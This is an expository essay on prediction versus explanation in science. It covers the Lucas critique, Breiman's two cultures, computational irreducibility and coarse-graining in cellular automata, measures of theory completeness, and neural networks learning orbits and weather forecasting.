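By the 1970s economists had large models with separate equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), accepted that these models forecast well over short periods but argued that this was no evidence that economists could use them to compare policies. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect. If a new policy changes their expectations, it changes the equations too.

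Lucas applied this to the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment. The major models implied that a government could keep unemployment permanently lower, and so output higher, by accepting permanently higher inflation. In his alternative model, a seller who sees her price rise can't tell at once whether demand for her goods has grown or all prices have gone up. She produces more to the extent that she thinks demand for them has grown. Inflation therefore raises output only when it is higher than people expected.

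Suppose that the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, follows the rule

gap = 2 × (inflation − expected inflation).

If people always expect 2 per cent inflation, years with inflation of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per cent have gaps of −2, 0, 2 and 4. An economist who has no record of expectations will find that the line

gap = 2 × inflation − 4

fits every year exactly. It predicts a gap of 6 from 5 per cent inflation, so the government decides to keep inflation at 5 per cent. Let expectations rise by one percentage point a year until they catch up:

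| Year of the policy | Inflation (%) | Expected inflation (%) | Gap from the fitted line | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The gain is gone by the fourth year. If the government had announced the policy and people had believed it, there would have been no gain. Returning to 2 per cent inflation while people still expect 5 produces a gap of −6, which is a recession, although the fitted line predicts a gap of 0.

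The fitted line fails because its constant, −4, is −2 times the inflation people used to expect. Once they expect 5 per cent, the line becomes 2 × inflation − 10. Lucas noted that forecasters routinely made such adjustments when their recent forecasts had erred in one direction. Refitting can keep next quarter's forecast accurate, but a government can't use it to predict what an untried policy will do.

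The slope can change as well. In Lucas's model it is

*β* × *τ*²/(*σ*² + *τ*²),

where *β* is how strongly sellers respond to a rise in their own price compared with other prices, *τ*² is how much prices vary between markets, and *σ*² is how unpredictable the general price level is. If *β* is 4 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 2. A more erratic policy that triples *σ*² reduces it to 1, because sellers have more reason to attribute a price rise to general inflation.

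Such errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment, which earlier economists had treated as permanent. A firm that expects the credit to end soon has a reason to invest while it lasts. Lucas supposed that the credit was available for one year at a time, with gaps averaging five years, and calculated that its effect on the amount of equipment that firms wanted would be about 4.5 times the earlier estimate. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and said that slower adjustment would probably make the ratio somewhat smaller. Expectations may also matter in finance, where some predictors of share returns weaken after researchers publish them.

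How much people's behaviour changes in a given case is a factual question. Many Keynesian economists doubted that Lucas's argument explained the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon, who found that the same argument applied to the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent proposed for evaluating policies. Grossman proposes modelling the government's choices as well as everyone else's.

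### Explanations that leave causes out

Some good explanations seem to leave out most of the causes. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), Robert Batterman and Collin Rice discuss a crude computer model of a fluid. Its particles move along a grid of triangles at a single speed and change direction when they meet, while their number and total momentum stay the same. The particles barely resemble water molecules, but on a large scale the model flows as many real liquids do, fastest in the middle of a pipe and more slowly towards the walls.

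A requirement like Kaplan and Craver's seems to exclude this model. Batterman and Rice think it explains the flow because physicists can show that the details of the molecules don't matter. A causal theorist may reply that the model still shares some important features with water, such as the conservation of momentum. Physicists had earlier tried a square grid, but it has too little symmetry, so the flow wrongly depended on its direction relative to the grid. Batterman and Rice answer that listing the shared features is not enough, because we also need to know why they suffice and the rest are irrelevant. But calling the molecular details irrelevant means that replacing one sort of molecule with another would leave the pattern of flow unchanged, which is a claim about interventions. Minimal models are therefore a stronger objection to Kaplan and Craver than to Woodward.

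Mathematical explanations are harder for Woodward's approach to handle. In the eighteenth century Königsberg had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and nobody could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler showed that such a walk is possible only if at most two areas have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. What caused anyone to take a particular route is irrelevant to this explanation. Woodward's approach can handle part of it, because building one more bridge between two of the areas would have made the walk possible. But nobody can intervene on Euler's theorem. Woodward mentions a similar explanation, in which the stability of the planets' orbits depends on space having three dimensions. He suggests that some explanations may show what would have been different even though no intervention could make that difference.

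A causal account can also be too large to understand. Hilary Putnam asked in the 1970s why a square peg 15/16 of an inch wide won't go through a round hole one inch across. The paths of all the atoms would include every cause, but it is much more useful to know that the peg is rigid and measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. Causal theorists can reply that an explanation needs only the factors that make a difference to what we are asking about. Woodward's account allows large-scale variables such as the peg's width, but it gives little help in finding them. Engineers face this problem with a trained neural network. They can change any weight and run the network again, but billions of such results would not give them a manageable set of variables.

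### What the causal view asks of a model

In the inflation example, the fitted line and the equation with expectations make the same predictions for every year in the old record, so setting some of those years aside as a test would not show which is right. If the only standard were how well each compresses that record, the line would be at least as good, because it needs no information about expectations. Their predictions differ for a policy of 5 per cent inflation that the government announces in advance. That case is out of distribution, meaning it is unlike the cases used to fit the line.

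Even the equation with expectations holds only for a limited range of changes, since a more erratic policy would alter its slope. On the causal view, anyone who offers a model as an explanation must say which changes it covers, and the model must correctly predict the effects of those changes in advance.

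## The view that some systems have no short theory

Unificationists and causal theorists both hope for a theory small enough for a person to work with. Some statisticians, neuroscientists and economists doubt that every system has one. They suspect that the smallest accurate model of a brain or a market has so many parameters that nobody could understand it. Scientists could then predict what such a system will do, but could not explain it in a way that anyone would understand.

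### Two cultures of statistics

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), Leo Breiman, a statistician and former consultant, made an early case for putting prediction first. Suppose a hospital has records of its patients' test results and survival. Most statisticians would assume a particular formula linking the results to the chance of survival, estimate the numbers in it, and treat those numbers as facts about the disease. Breiman called this the data modelling culture and guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to it. He objected that the numbers describe the formula, and describe the disease only if the formula is a good model of nature.

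In the algorithmic modelling culture, which Breiman preferred, statisticians treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any procedure that predicts new cases well. Breiman compared the two approaches on records of 155 people with hepatitis. A standard formula made wrong predictions for 17.4 per cent of new patients. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees grown with some randomness, made wrong predictions for 12.3 per cent. Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability.

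There are 142,506 ways to choose five measurements out of thirty for a small model, and Breiman observed that many of the resulting models usually fit almost as well as the best one. Each gives a different account of which measurements matter, so a statistician who keeps the best one can understand its account but has little reason to believe it. Breiman therefore thought a more accurate model was a more reliable source of knowledge about nature, and he used the forest to investigate which test results mattered.

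Galit Shmueli, in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010), showed that a true model can predict worse than a false one. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is variation that no model can predict, bias is error from the model's form, and variance is error from estimating the model's parameters from limited data. Suppose a fertiliser adds 1 kg to a plot's yield on average, but the gain varies between plots with a standard deviation of 5 kg. An agronomist tries it on ten plots and uses the average gain to predict the next one. Her expected squared error is 27.5, with 25 from noise and 2.5 from variance. A colleague who assumes that the fertiliser does nothing has an expected squared error of 26, with 25 from noise and 1 from bias, so he predicts better even though his assumption is false. Her predictions become better than his once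 she has more than 25 plots. Scientists who choose models only by their predictions may therefore discard a correct explanation because they have too little data.

### Fitting without rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, apply the argument to the brain. They estimate that each cubic millimetre of human cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections. They think experience tunes these connections without the brain forming an explicit model of the rules behind what it perceives. They call this direct fit and believe artificial neural networks work the same way.

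Hasson and colleagues' main illustration is a network with about 180,600 weights, which they trained on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. Within that range, the network predicted new points as well as the sine formula, which has one free parameter. Outside it, on points as far out as −15 and 15, the network failed and the formula still worked. They then replaced the outer parts of the wave with a random curve and trained the network again on points from the whole range. The network now predicted new points everywhere, while the formula failed outside the middle. They conclude that in a complicated world, broad experience can produce the accurate predictions we usually expect from a rule.

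The researchers built the random curve to have no simple rule. In the original experiment, a one-parameter rule existed, but the network's success within its range gave no sign of it. We therefore can't conclude from a large model's accurate predictions that no small model exists. A systematic search can't settle the question either, because mathematicians have proved that no general procedure finds the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Finding a program that works gives only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one.

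Whether a model is too large to understand also depends on what counts as understanding. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, uses a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculations. Older models of neurons in the visual system pass this test. A neuroscientist using one can tell at once that more light on the part of the visual field that excites the neuron will make it respond more strongly. Neural networks predict these neurons' responses much better, but they don't let neuroscientists form such expectations. Chirimuuta finds the same trade-off between prediction and intelligibility in models of the motor cortex, though she doesn't extend it to all of neuroscience. On her account, intelligibility also depends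 on scientists' skills and background knowledge, so a model that is opaque now may become intelligible later.

The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *The Marginal Revolution*, expects intuition to lose its central role in economics. His main example is marginalism, the principle that a good's value depends on what one more unit is worth to someone who already has a certain amount. By this principle, water is cheap even though nobody can live without it, because most people already have plenty. Cowen thinks marginalism is becoming less important in frontier research, perhaps for the better, and that the value of intuitive thinking can fall very quickly. The asset-pricing model with 360,000 parameters that puzzled Benzon is the kind of model that would make economists' intuitions less useful.

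Cowen's claim is about which methods economists will find worthwhile, and it could be true even if economies have short theories. His examples also show what would be lost without such explanations. He suggests that Mexicans who expect to work in a Texas supermarket have less reason to stay at school, because the job pays no more to someone with a diploma. Anyone who accepts this can work out what might happen if the supermarket started paying more for diplomas. A model that only predicts how long people stay at school under present conditions is not enough to work this out.

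### A short rule without a shortcut

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram gives a different reason to doubt that science can deal with every system. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985), he treats physical processes as computations. If we know a system's laws, we can always find out what it will do by simulating every step, but physicists usually look for a quicker method. An astronomer with a formula for a planet's orbit can calculate where the planet will be after a million circuits without simulating each one. A computationally irreducible system has no such shortcut to its exact outcome.

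Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each with the value 0 or 1, which all change at once. A cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Rule 30 makes the middle cell 1 after the patterns 100, 011, 010 and 001, and 0 after the others. If we list the eight results in order from 111 to 000, we get 00011110, which is 30 in binary. A row with a single 1 develops like this:

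| Step | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| 3 | 0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 |

The middle column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and goes on with no pattern that anyone has found. To learn its millionth value, we seem to have to run the rule about a million times.

Rule 90 is different. It makes a cell 1 if exactly one of its neighbours is 1. From a single 1 it produces an intricate nested pattern of triangles, but the cell *k* places from the centre after *t* steps is 1 exactly when the binomial coefficient

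C(*t*, (*t* + *k*)/2)

is odd, and 0 whenever *t* + *k* is odd. We can check whether the coefficient is odd by comparing the binary digits of its two numbers. For step one million that means comparing twenty digits, so rule 90 is reducible.

Nobody has proved that rule 30 lacks a similar shortcut. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) describes the rule as "almost certainly" irreducible, and Wolfram has offered a prize for settling whether its middle column has a shortcut. His wider claim about nature is also unproven. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he says he strongly suspects that most behaviour that looks complex is irreducible.

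If rule 30 is irreducible, there is no quick way to work out its consequences, but the rule is still a perfectly accurate theory that takes up only eight bits. Many trained networks, by contrast, take millions of parameters to describe but only a fraction of a second to make each prediction. Irreducibility is therefore a poor argument for the view that some systems have no short theory, because it concerns how long a calculation takes, not the length of the theory.

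### Simple rules for blocks of cells

People rarely want to know the value of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, asked whether a complex automaton becomes simpler if we look only at a summary of it. This is coarse-graining, which replaces many detailed variables by fewer summary variables that follow rules of their own. They divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and used a function *P* to turn each block into one coarse cell. If *f* is the original rule, they looked for a coarse rule *g* such that

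*P*(*f* applied *N* times to the row) = *g*(*P*(row))

for every possible starting row. In other words, running the automaton and then summarising it must give exactly the same result as summarising it first and then running the simpler rule.

They found such a rule for rule 146, which makes a cell 1 after the patterns 111, 100 and 001 and otherwise produces 0. Its behaviour looks random. Take blocks of three cells, and let the coarse cell be 1 only if all three cells are 1. Here is a short run, with only 0s outside the starting row:

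| Step | Cells under rule 146 | Coarse cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 111 111 010 011 | 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 011 111 110 001 100 | |
| 2 | 001 111 101 010 011 | |
| 3 | 010 111 000 001 100 | 0 1 0 0 0 |

The coarse cells obey rule 128, under which a cell is 1 only if it and both its neighbours were 1 at the previous step. Working backwards shows why. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the previous step, because the patterns 100 and 001 can produce at most two adjacent 1s. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. A block is therefore all 1s after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all 1s at the start.

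Rule 128 is easy to understand because solid regions of 1s shrink from the edges at a steady rate. It also applies no matter what the rest of the row contains. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small part of a starting row without changing the coarse cells. The change spread without limit through the original automaton but never affected the coarse one. But rule 128 describes only the solid regions, and the rest of the pattern is as hard to predict as before.

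Other summaries are closer to what someone might want to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), treat rule 184 as a model of one-lane traffic, in which each 1 is a car that moves forward if the next space is empty. They group the road into pairs of spaces and count the cars in each pair. The three possible counts correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam, and the counts change over time according to their own rule.

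Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them that swap left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspected that these rules had defeated them only because they lacked computing power. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (2020), Song and Grochow searched every block size up to seven cells and found 56 new reductions of one of the 256 rules to another, but none for these 16. They left open whether larger blocks would work.

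The figure of 240 makes the result look stronger than it is, because some of the reductions reveal very little. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, and one of its coarse versions depends only on the fact that the sequence 01010 can never appear after the start. A better example is an automaton with 14 possible values per cell, which can carry out any computation that a computer can. If the entries its designers left open are chosen suitably, it has a coarse version with four values that never change, which correctly tracks three kinds of lasting structure. An irreducible system can therefore have a theory of summary variables, even though there is no shortcut to every detail. Wolfram accepts this, and says that irreducible systems always contain "pockets" of reducibility, where most science takes place. The quantity we care about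 may or may not lie in one of these pockets, depending on the system.

### Understanding at a coarse scale

David Krakauer (2023) draws this contrast in *Unifying complexity science and machine learning*, describing complexity science as coarse-grained understanding and machine learning as fine-grained prediction. He doesn't think scientists have to choose between them. Natural selection and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, are simple processes that produce models with very many parameters. Krakauer suggests looking for simplicity in the process, as Linehan did with network architectures. He also expects the large models to contain regularities with only a few dimensions, which scientists can extract and study.

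Engineers use fluid dynamics to predict the flow of water from bulk quantities such as pressure, without tracking each molecule. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) calls a theory of this kind an effective theory.

Krakauer and colleagues also give a reason to be cautious about applying the lesson of the automata to brains and markets. Water molecules and the cells of an automaton are alike and follow the same laws, and Israeli and Goldenfeld rely on that uniformity. With blocks of two cells, about a third of the 256 rules reduce to another two-value rule, whereas a random four-value rule does so only about once in 16 million attempts. They think the difference arises because the blocks' behaviour still follows from one short rule. But a brain or an economy takes in information from a complicated environment, which adjusts its parts individually.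 Krakauer and colleagues think such systems can still have useful summary variables, but the argument from uniformity gives much less reason to expect them.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi et al., 2026) introduces a measure that helps to distinguish a system that needs a large theory from one that merely looks random. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. Its definition starts from the sum *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) in minimum description length, but allows only hypotheses that the observer can run within a fixed time. For the hypothesis that makes the sum smallest, *L*(*H*) is the epiplexity, and *L*(*D*|*H*), averaged over the data the source might produce, is the part that remains random to this observer.

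A series of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because no hypothesis shortens it. The middle column of rule 30 also has almost none for an observer without time to run the rule. An observer with enough time can replace the column with a few lines of code, so both parts of the sum are small for her. Epiplexity is high only when a long hypothesis shortens the data by more than its own length, which is what people mean when they say that a system has no short theory.

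A short theory may exist even when epiplexity is high. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a program that simulates a financial crisis. A risk model can learn a lot from the simulated prices and may need many parameters to do it. But if the model's designers are given the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices can collapse, because the code already contains the structure of the prices. In practice, researchers estimate epiplexity from how a network learns, so a high estimate may also reflect a poor choice of network. The measure also doesn't show whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

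### How much a theory leaves out

The economists and computer scientists Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a more practical measure in 2022. They wanted to know how much of what anyone could predict a given theory actually predicts. As they explain in an earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), a theory's accuracy is hard to interpret alone because nobody can predict most economic behaviour perfectly. They therefore define completeness as

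(naive error − theory error) / (naive error − best achievable error).

*Theory as data compression* (2026) describes a model's completeness as the share of the possible reduction in error that the model achieves. The possible reduction is the gap between the naive error, which comes from a simple rule of thumb, and the lowest error achievable with the same information, which machine learning can estimate.

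Take three lotteries that pay £100 with a chance of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, and ask a large number of people what sure sum they would accept instead. Suppose that their average answers are £19, £44 and £78, and that individual answers vary around each average with a variance of 100. Nobody who knows only the lottery can do better than predict its average answer, so the best achievable error is 100. A naive rule is to predict the average payout of £10, £50 or £90. It misses the average answers by 9, 6 and 12, which adds (81 + 36 + 144)/3 = 87 to the error and makes it 187. Now consider the theory that answers rise in a straight line with the chance of winning. The best line gives £17.50, £47 and £76.50 and has an error of 104.5, so its completeness is

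(187 − 104.5) / (187 − 100) ≈ 0.95.

However, a theory can score well because it is flexible enough to fit anything. Fudenberg, Liang and Wayne Gao therefore proposed a companion measure, restrictiveness, in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020). They fit a theory to many invented data sets and compare its average error with that of the naive rule. For the lotteries, suppose that each invented average is either £10 above or £10 below the average payout. This gives eight data sets, in all of which people value a better chance more highly. The naive rule has a squared error of 100 in every set. The best straight line has a squared error of 0 in two sets, about 22 in four and about 89 in two. Its mean error is about 33, so the theory's restrictiveness is 33/100, or about a third.

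| Theory | Numbers to fit | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Average payout, moved a fixed proportion towards £50 | 1 | 84% | 67% |
| Straight line | 2 | 95% | 33% |
| A separate number for each lottery | 3 | 100% | 0% |

The last theory predicts best, but it would have done so whatever people had answered. Cowen makes a similar distinction within marginalism. Economists can use marginalism to predict how people will respond to an incentive, or to redescribe any choice afterwards as a comparison at the margin. Used in the second way, it has no restrictiveness.

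Economists have applied both measures to prospect theory, an influential theory of how people value risky options. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that a popular version has high completeness for lotteries like these. Restrictiveness shows how much of that success could be due to the theory's flexibility. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) extends completeness to all the predictions a theory allows, so a theory scores lower if many of its parameter settings fit badly.

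These measures make the dispute about short theories more concrete. If a restrictive theory is 95 per cent complete, a network with the same information can remove at most the remaining 5 per cent of the avoidable error, so there is little reason to call the system beyond human understanding. If the best existing theory is only 10 per cent complete, it misses regularities that a better short theory might still capture.

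Completeness also depends on the information available to the theory and on the data used to test it. The economist's fitted line for inflation and output was 100 per cent complete on the old data but made wrong predictions under the new policy.

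## Learned models of systems whose physics is known

Because scientists know the laws that govern the parts of a solar system, the atmosphere or a protein, they can check whether a network that predicts one of these systems has learned those laws or has only fitted the system's behaviour. Planets are the easiest case, because the law of gravity is a single short equation and a computer can generate any number of orbits from it.

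### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences. The sequences listed the positions of a sun and its planets at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide and trained the network to predict the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect match.

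The researchers tested whether the network had also acquired Newton's mechanics by looking at how it generalises from a few examples. In Newton's theory, a planet's future depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small data sets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities, and briefly retrained the network on each. A network organised around Newton's quantities should give similar answers for orbits where those quantities are similar. This one often gave different answers for such orbits, and it often gave similar answers for orbits that were very unlike each other.

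They then trained the network to output the force on each planet. Its forces for our own solar system were poor, even after it had seen 1 per cent of the true ones. For a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they ran a program that searches for the formula that best summarises the network's answers. The correct formula is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

but the program found a different formula for each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

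One part of this test is harsh because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, and the recorded positions contain almost no information about that mass. The mass cancels out of the orbit, as in the derivation of Kepler's third law. The force per kilogram would have been a fairer target, but the lack of information about mass is no justification for a law of gravity that omits distance.

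Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the bins. The network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501, and it learned this only roughly. Their best attempt to recover the coordinates from the codes reached an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. With coordinates this imprecise, the network can hardly calculate distances or their squares.

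The researchers trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, and added noise to the past positions so that the networks learned to correct small errors. A network given the last 100 positions now predicted orbits well, but its method was closer to Kepler's than to Newton's. The researchers could read the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse from its internal activity almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, and the force less well, at about 0.9. When they gave the network only the last two positions, the result reversed, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

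Two positions are enough because, over a short time Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δ*t*².

Suppose a planet circles the Sun at radius 1, in units where *GM* = 1, and its position is recorded at intervals of Δ*t* = 0.2. It is now at (1, 0) and was last recorded at (0.980, −0.199). Without gravity it would move in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity accelerates it towards the Sun at 1 unit, which reduces the first coordinate by Δ*t*² = 0.04 and gives (0.980, 0.199), the correct position to three decimals. A network given only two positions has to compute that acceleration, but a network given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue along it.

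The formula also makes the result less surprising. Rearranging it gives the acceleration from three successive positions, so a network that accurately predicts the third position from the first two has already computed something equivalent to the force. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network could not learn how planets would move around a heavier one, which was the kind of question that gave Newton's theory its advantage over Kepler's rule.

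The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, because small errors in a force add up from step to step. Researchers who chose between the two by accuracy alone would have chosen the one that fitted ellipses. Liu and colleagues got a network to compute forces by restricting its input, and they knew which restriction to impose because they already knew Newton's theory.

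### Forecasting the weather

The theory of the weather is longer but just as well established. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed forecasting the weather by solving the equations of physics, and national weather services have done so by computer since the 1950s. The central equation is Newton's second law for a kilogram of air:

d**v**/d*t* = −(1/*ρ*)∇*p* − 2**Ω** × **v** + **g** + **F**.

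Here **v** is the wind, *ρ* the density of the air, *p* its pressure, **Ω** the Earth's rotation, **g** gravity and **F** friction. The first term pushes air from high pressure towards low pressure, and the second turns it sideways because the Earth rotates. Further equations conserve mass, energy and water, and relate pressure to density and temperature. Nobody can solve them exactly for the whole atmosphere. A computer therefore divides the air into boxes and calculates how conditions in each box change, a few minutes at a time. Clouds and gusts are often smaller than a box, so modellers represent their average effect with approximate rules, which they partly tune to observations.

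These equations apply even to storms unlike any in the archives. Away from the ground and the equator, the first two terms nearly cancel. If the pressure falls by 2 hectopascals every 100 kilometres at a latitude of 50 degrees, and a cubic metre of air weighs 1.2 kilograms, the wind blows at about 15 metres per second. Doubling the pressure difference roughly doubles the wind speed.

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which appeared in *Science* in 2023, contains none of these equations. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million points on the globe. From the current state and the state six hours earlier, the network calculates how every number will change in the next six hours. It then repeats the calculation with its forecast as the current state, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The whole forecast takes less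 than a minute on one specialised chip. HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), takes about an hour on a supercomputer. GraphCast was more accurate than HRES on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast time.

GraphCast is therefore a simulation that takes less computation, not a formula for the outcome. To forecast next Friday's weather, it has to step through all the days before. *On Method* uses GraphCast as its main example of a model that compresses an irreducible system. It can do so without contradiction because GraphCast still forecasts step by step. GraphCast needs less computation partly because it takes six-hour steps and leaves out detail below about 28 kilometres.

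GraphCast also depends on physics more than its design suggests. It learned from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, using the years 1979 to 2017. ECMWF makes this reconstruction by running a physics-based model and repeatedly correcting it towards observations from weather stations, balloons and satellites. These instruments didn't measure all 227 quantities at a million points every six hours, so where observations are sparse, the values come largely from the model's equations. Most learned models still start each forecast from a state produced this way, although the first networks that forecast directly from observations have appeared. GraphCast's success therefore doesn't show that someone could have built it without a theory of the atmosphere.

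### Forecasting the past

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested how far such networks behave like the atmosphere by training some to run backwards. A physics-based model can't run backwards because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, and reversing these processes magnifies every small error until the calculation fails. But a network trained to predict yesterday's weather from today's remained useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart.

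The networks also lack the butterfly effect. In a physics-based model, a small disturbance spreads from the smallest scales to larger ones, and the smaller it is, the faster it grows at first. This limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, even from nearly perfect observations. In the networks, tiny disturbances grow much more slowly.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities, and some of the networks' accuracy, to coarse-graining of the training data. They tested this on a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small-scale disturbances. Networks trained on only the slow variables, sampled at long intervals, could forecast well and also run backwards. Networks of the same design trained on every variable at every time step behaved much more like the real equations. Their backward runs blew up, and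 small disturbances grew quickly. However, their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of the first networks.

Pangu-Weather, a Huawei system made up of separate networks with different time steps, shows a similar trade-off. The 24-hour network gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the one-hour network for only 2.0, but disturbances in the one-hour network grew more as physics predicts. The one-hour network also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up, so the artificial system is clearer evidence of the trade-off.

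These networks have learned rules for summary variables, in the sense of the previous section. They represent the average effect of small eddies without tracking individual ones, so they avoid the errors that eddies would introduce. Their accuracy comes partly from departing from the fundamental theory, yet they have captured some of the large-scale dynamics. In 2024 Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam gave Pangu-Weather starting conditions that never occur in nature, such as an average winter atmosphere with a steady source of heat over the tropical ocean. The network produced much the same pattern of winds that meteorologists had derived from the equations decades earlier, which it could not have done just by fitting familiar sequences of weather.

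### Storms and records

How well these models predict unprecedented weather matters more now that forecasters rely on them. ECMWF has run a learned model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025. That July, it added a learned ensemble, which produces many different forecasts for the same day. Google's WeatherNext Cyclones has run live since June 2025. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, written by the model's developers, reports that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center quickly adopted it.

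Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*) collected every case in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a location broke its 1979–2017 record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. GraphCast and a similar model, FuXi, predicted temperature better than HRES over all days at most lead times, but HRES beat every learned model on the records at almost every lead time. The networks' forecasts were too cool on the hottest days and too warm on the coldest, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the forecasts near the most extreme value in the training data.

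Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison was unfair. The models in Zhang's test give a single forecast and were trained to minimise its squared error. Suppose tomorrow's high has a 90 per cent chance of being 30°C and a 10 per cent chance of being a record 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average, 31°C. A network could estimate these probabilities correctly, forecast 31°C, and still be 9 degrees too low if the record occurs. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather rather than an average, so it can forecast 40°C, though sometimes on the wrong day.

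Wessel and colleagues therefore compared learned models that produce ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts of heat over land in 2022. They also included a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's forecasts, since weather services usually correct the raw output. The table gives their results for heat records as improvements in the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if a record was set, 0 if not).

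| Ensemble | Improvement over ECMWF, three days ahead | Records above every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | – | 39–45% |
| ECMWF, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

Ensembles of networks did not have similar trouble with heat in 2022, whether their forecasts were checked against weather station data or ECMWF's own analyses. Zhang and colleagues had expected them to, because the ensembles learn from the same archive. According to Physics World, Zhang's team is now testing such ensembles too.

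Neither study fully tests extrapolation. A temperature that sets a record for one place and month may be ordinary a month later or a few hundred kilometres away, so a network's training data may include many similar situations. Wessel and colleagues also define records relative to the years up to 2017, so if a model was trained on later years, its training data may include comparable heat in the same place.

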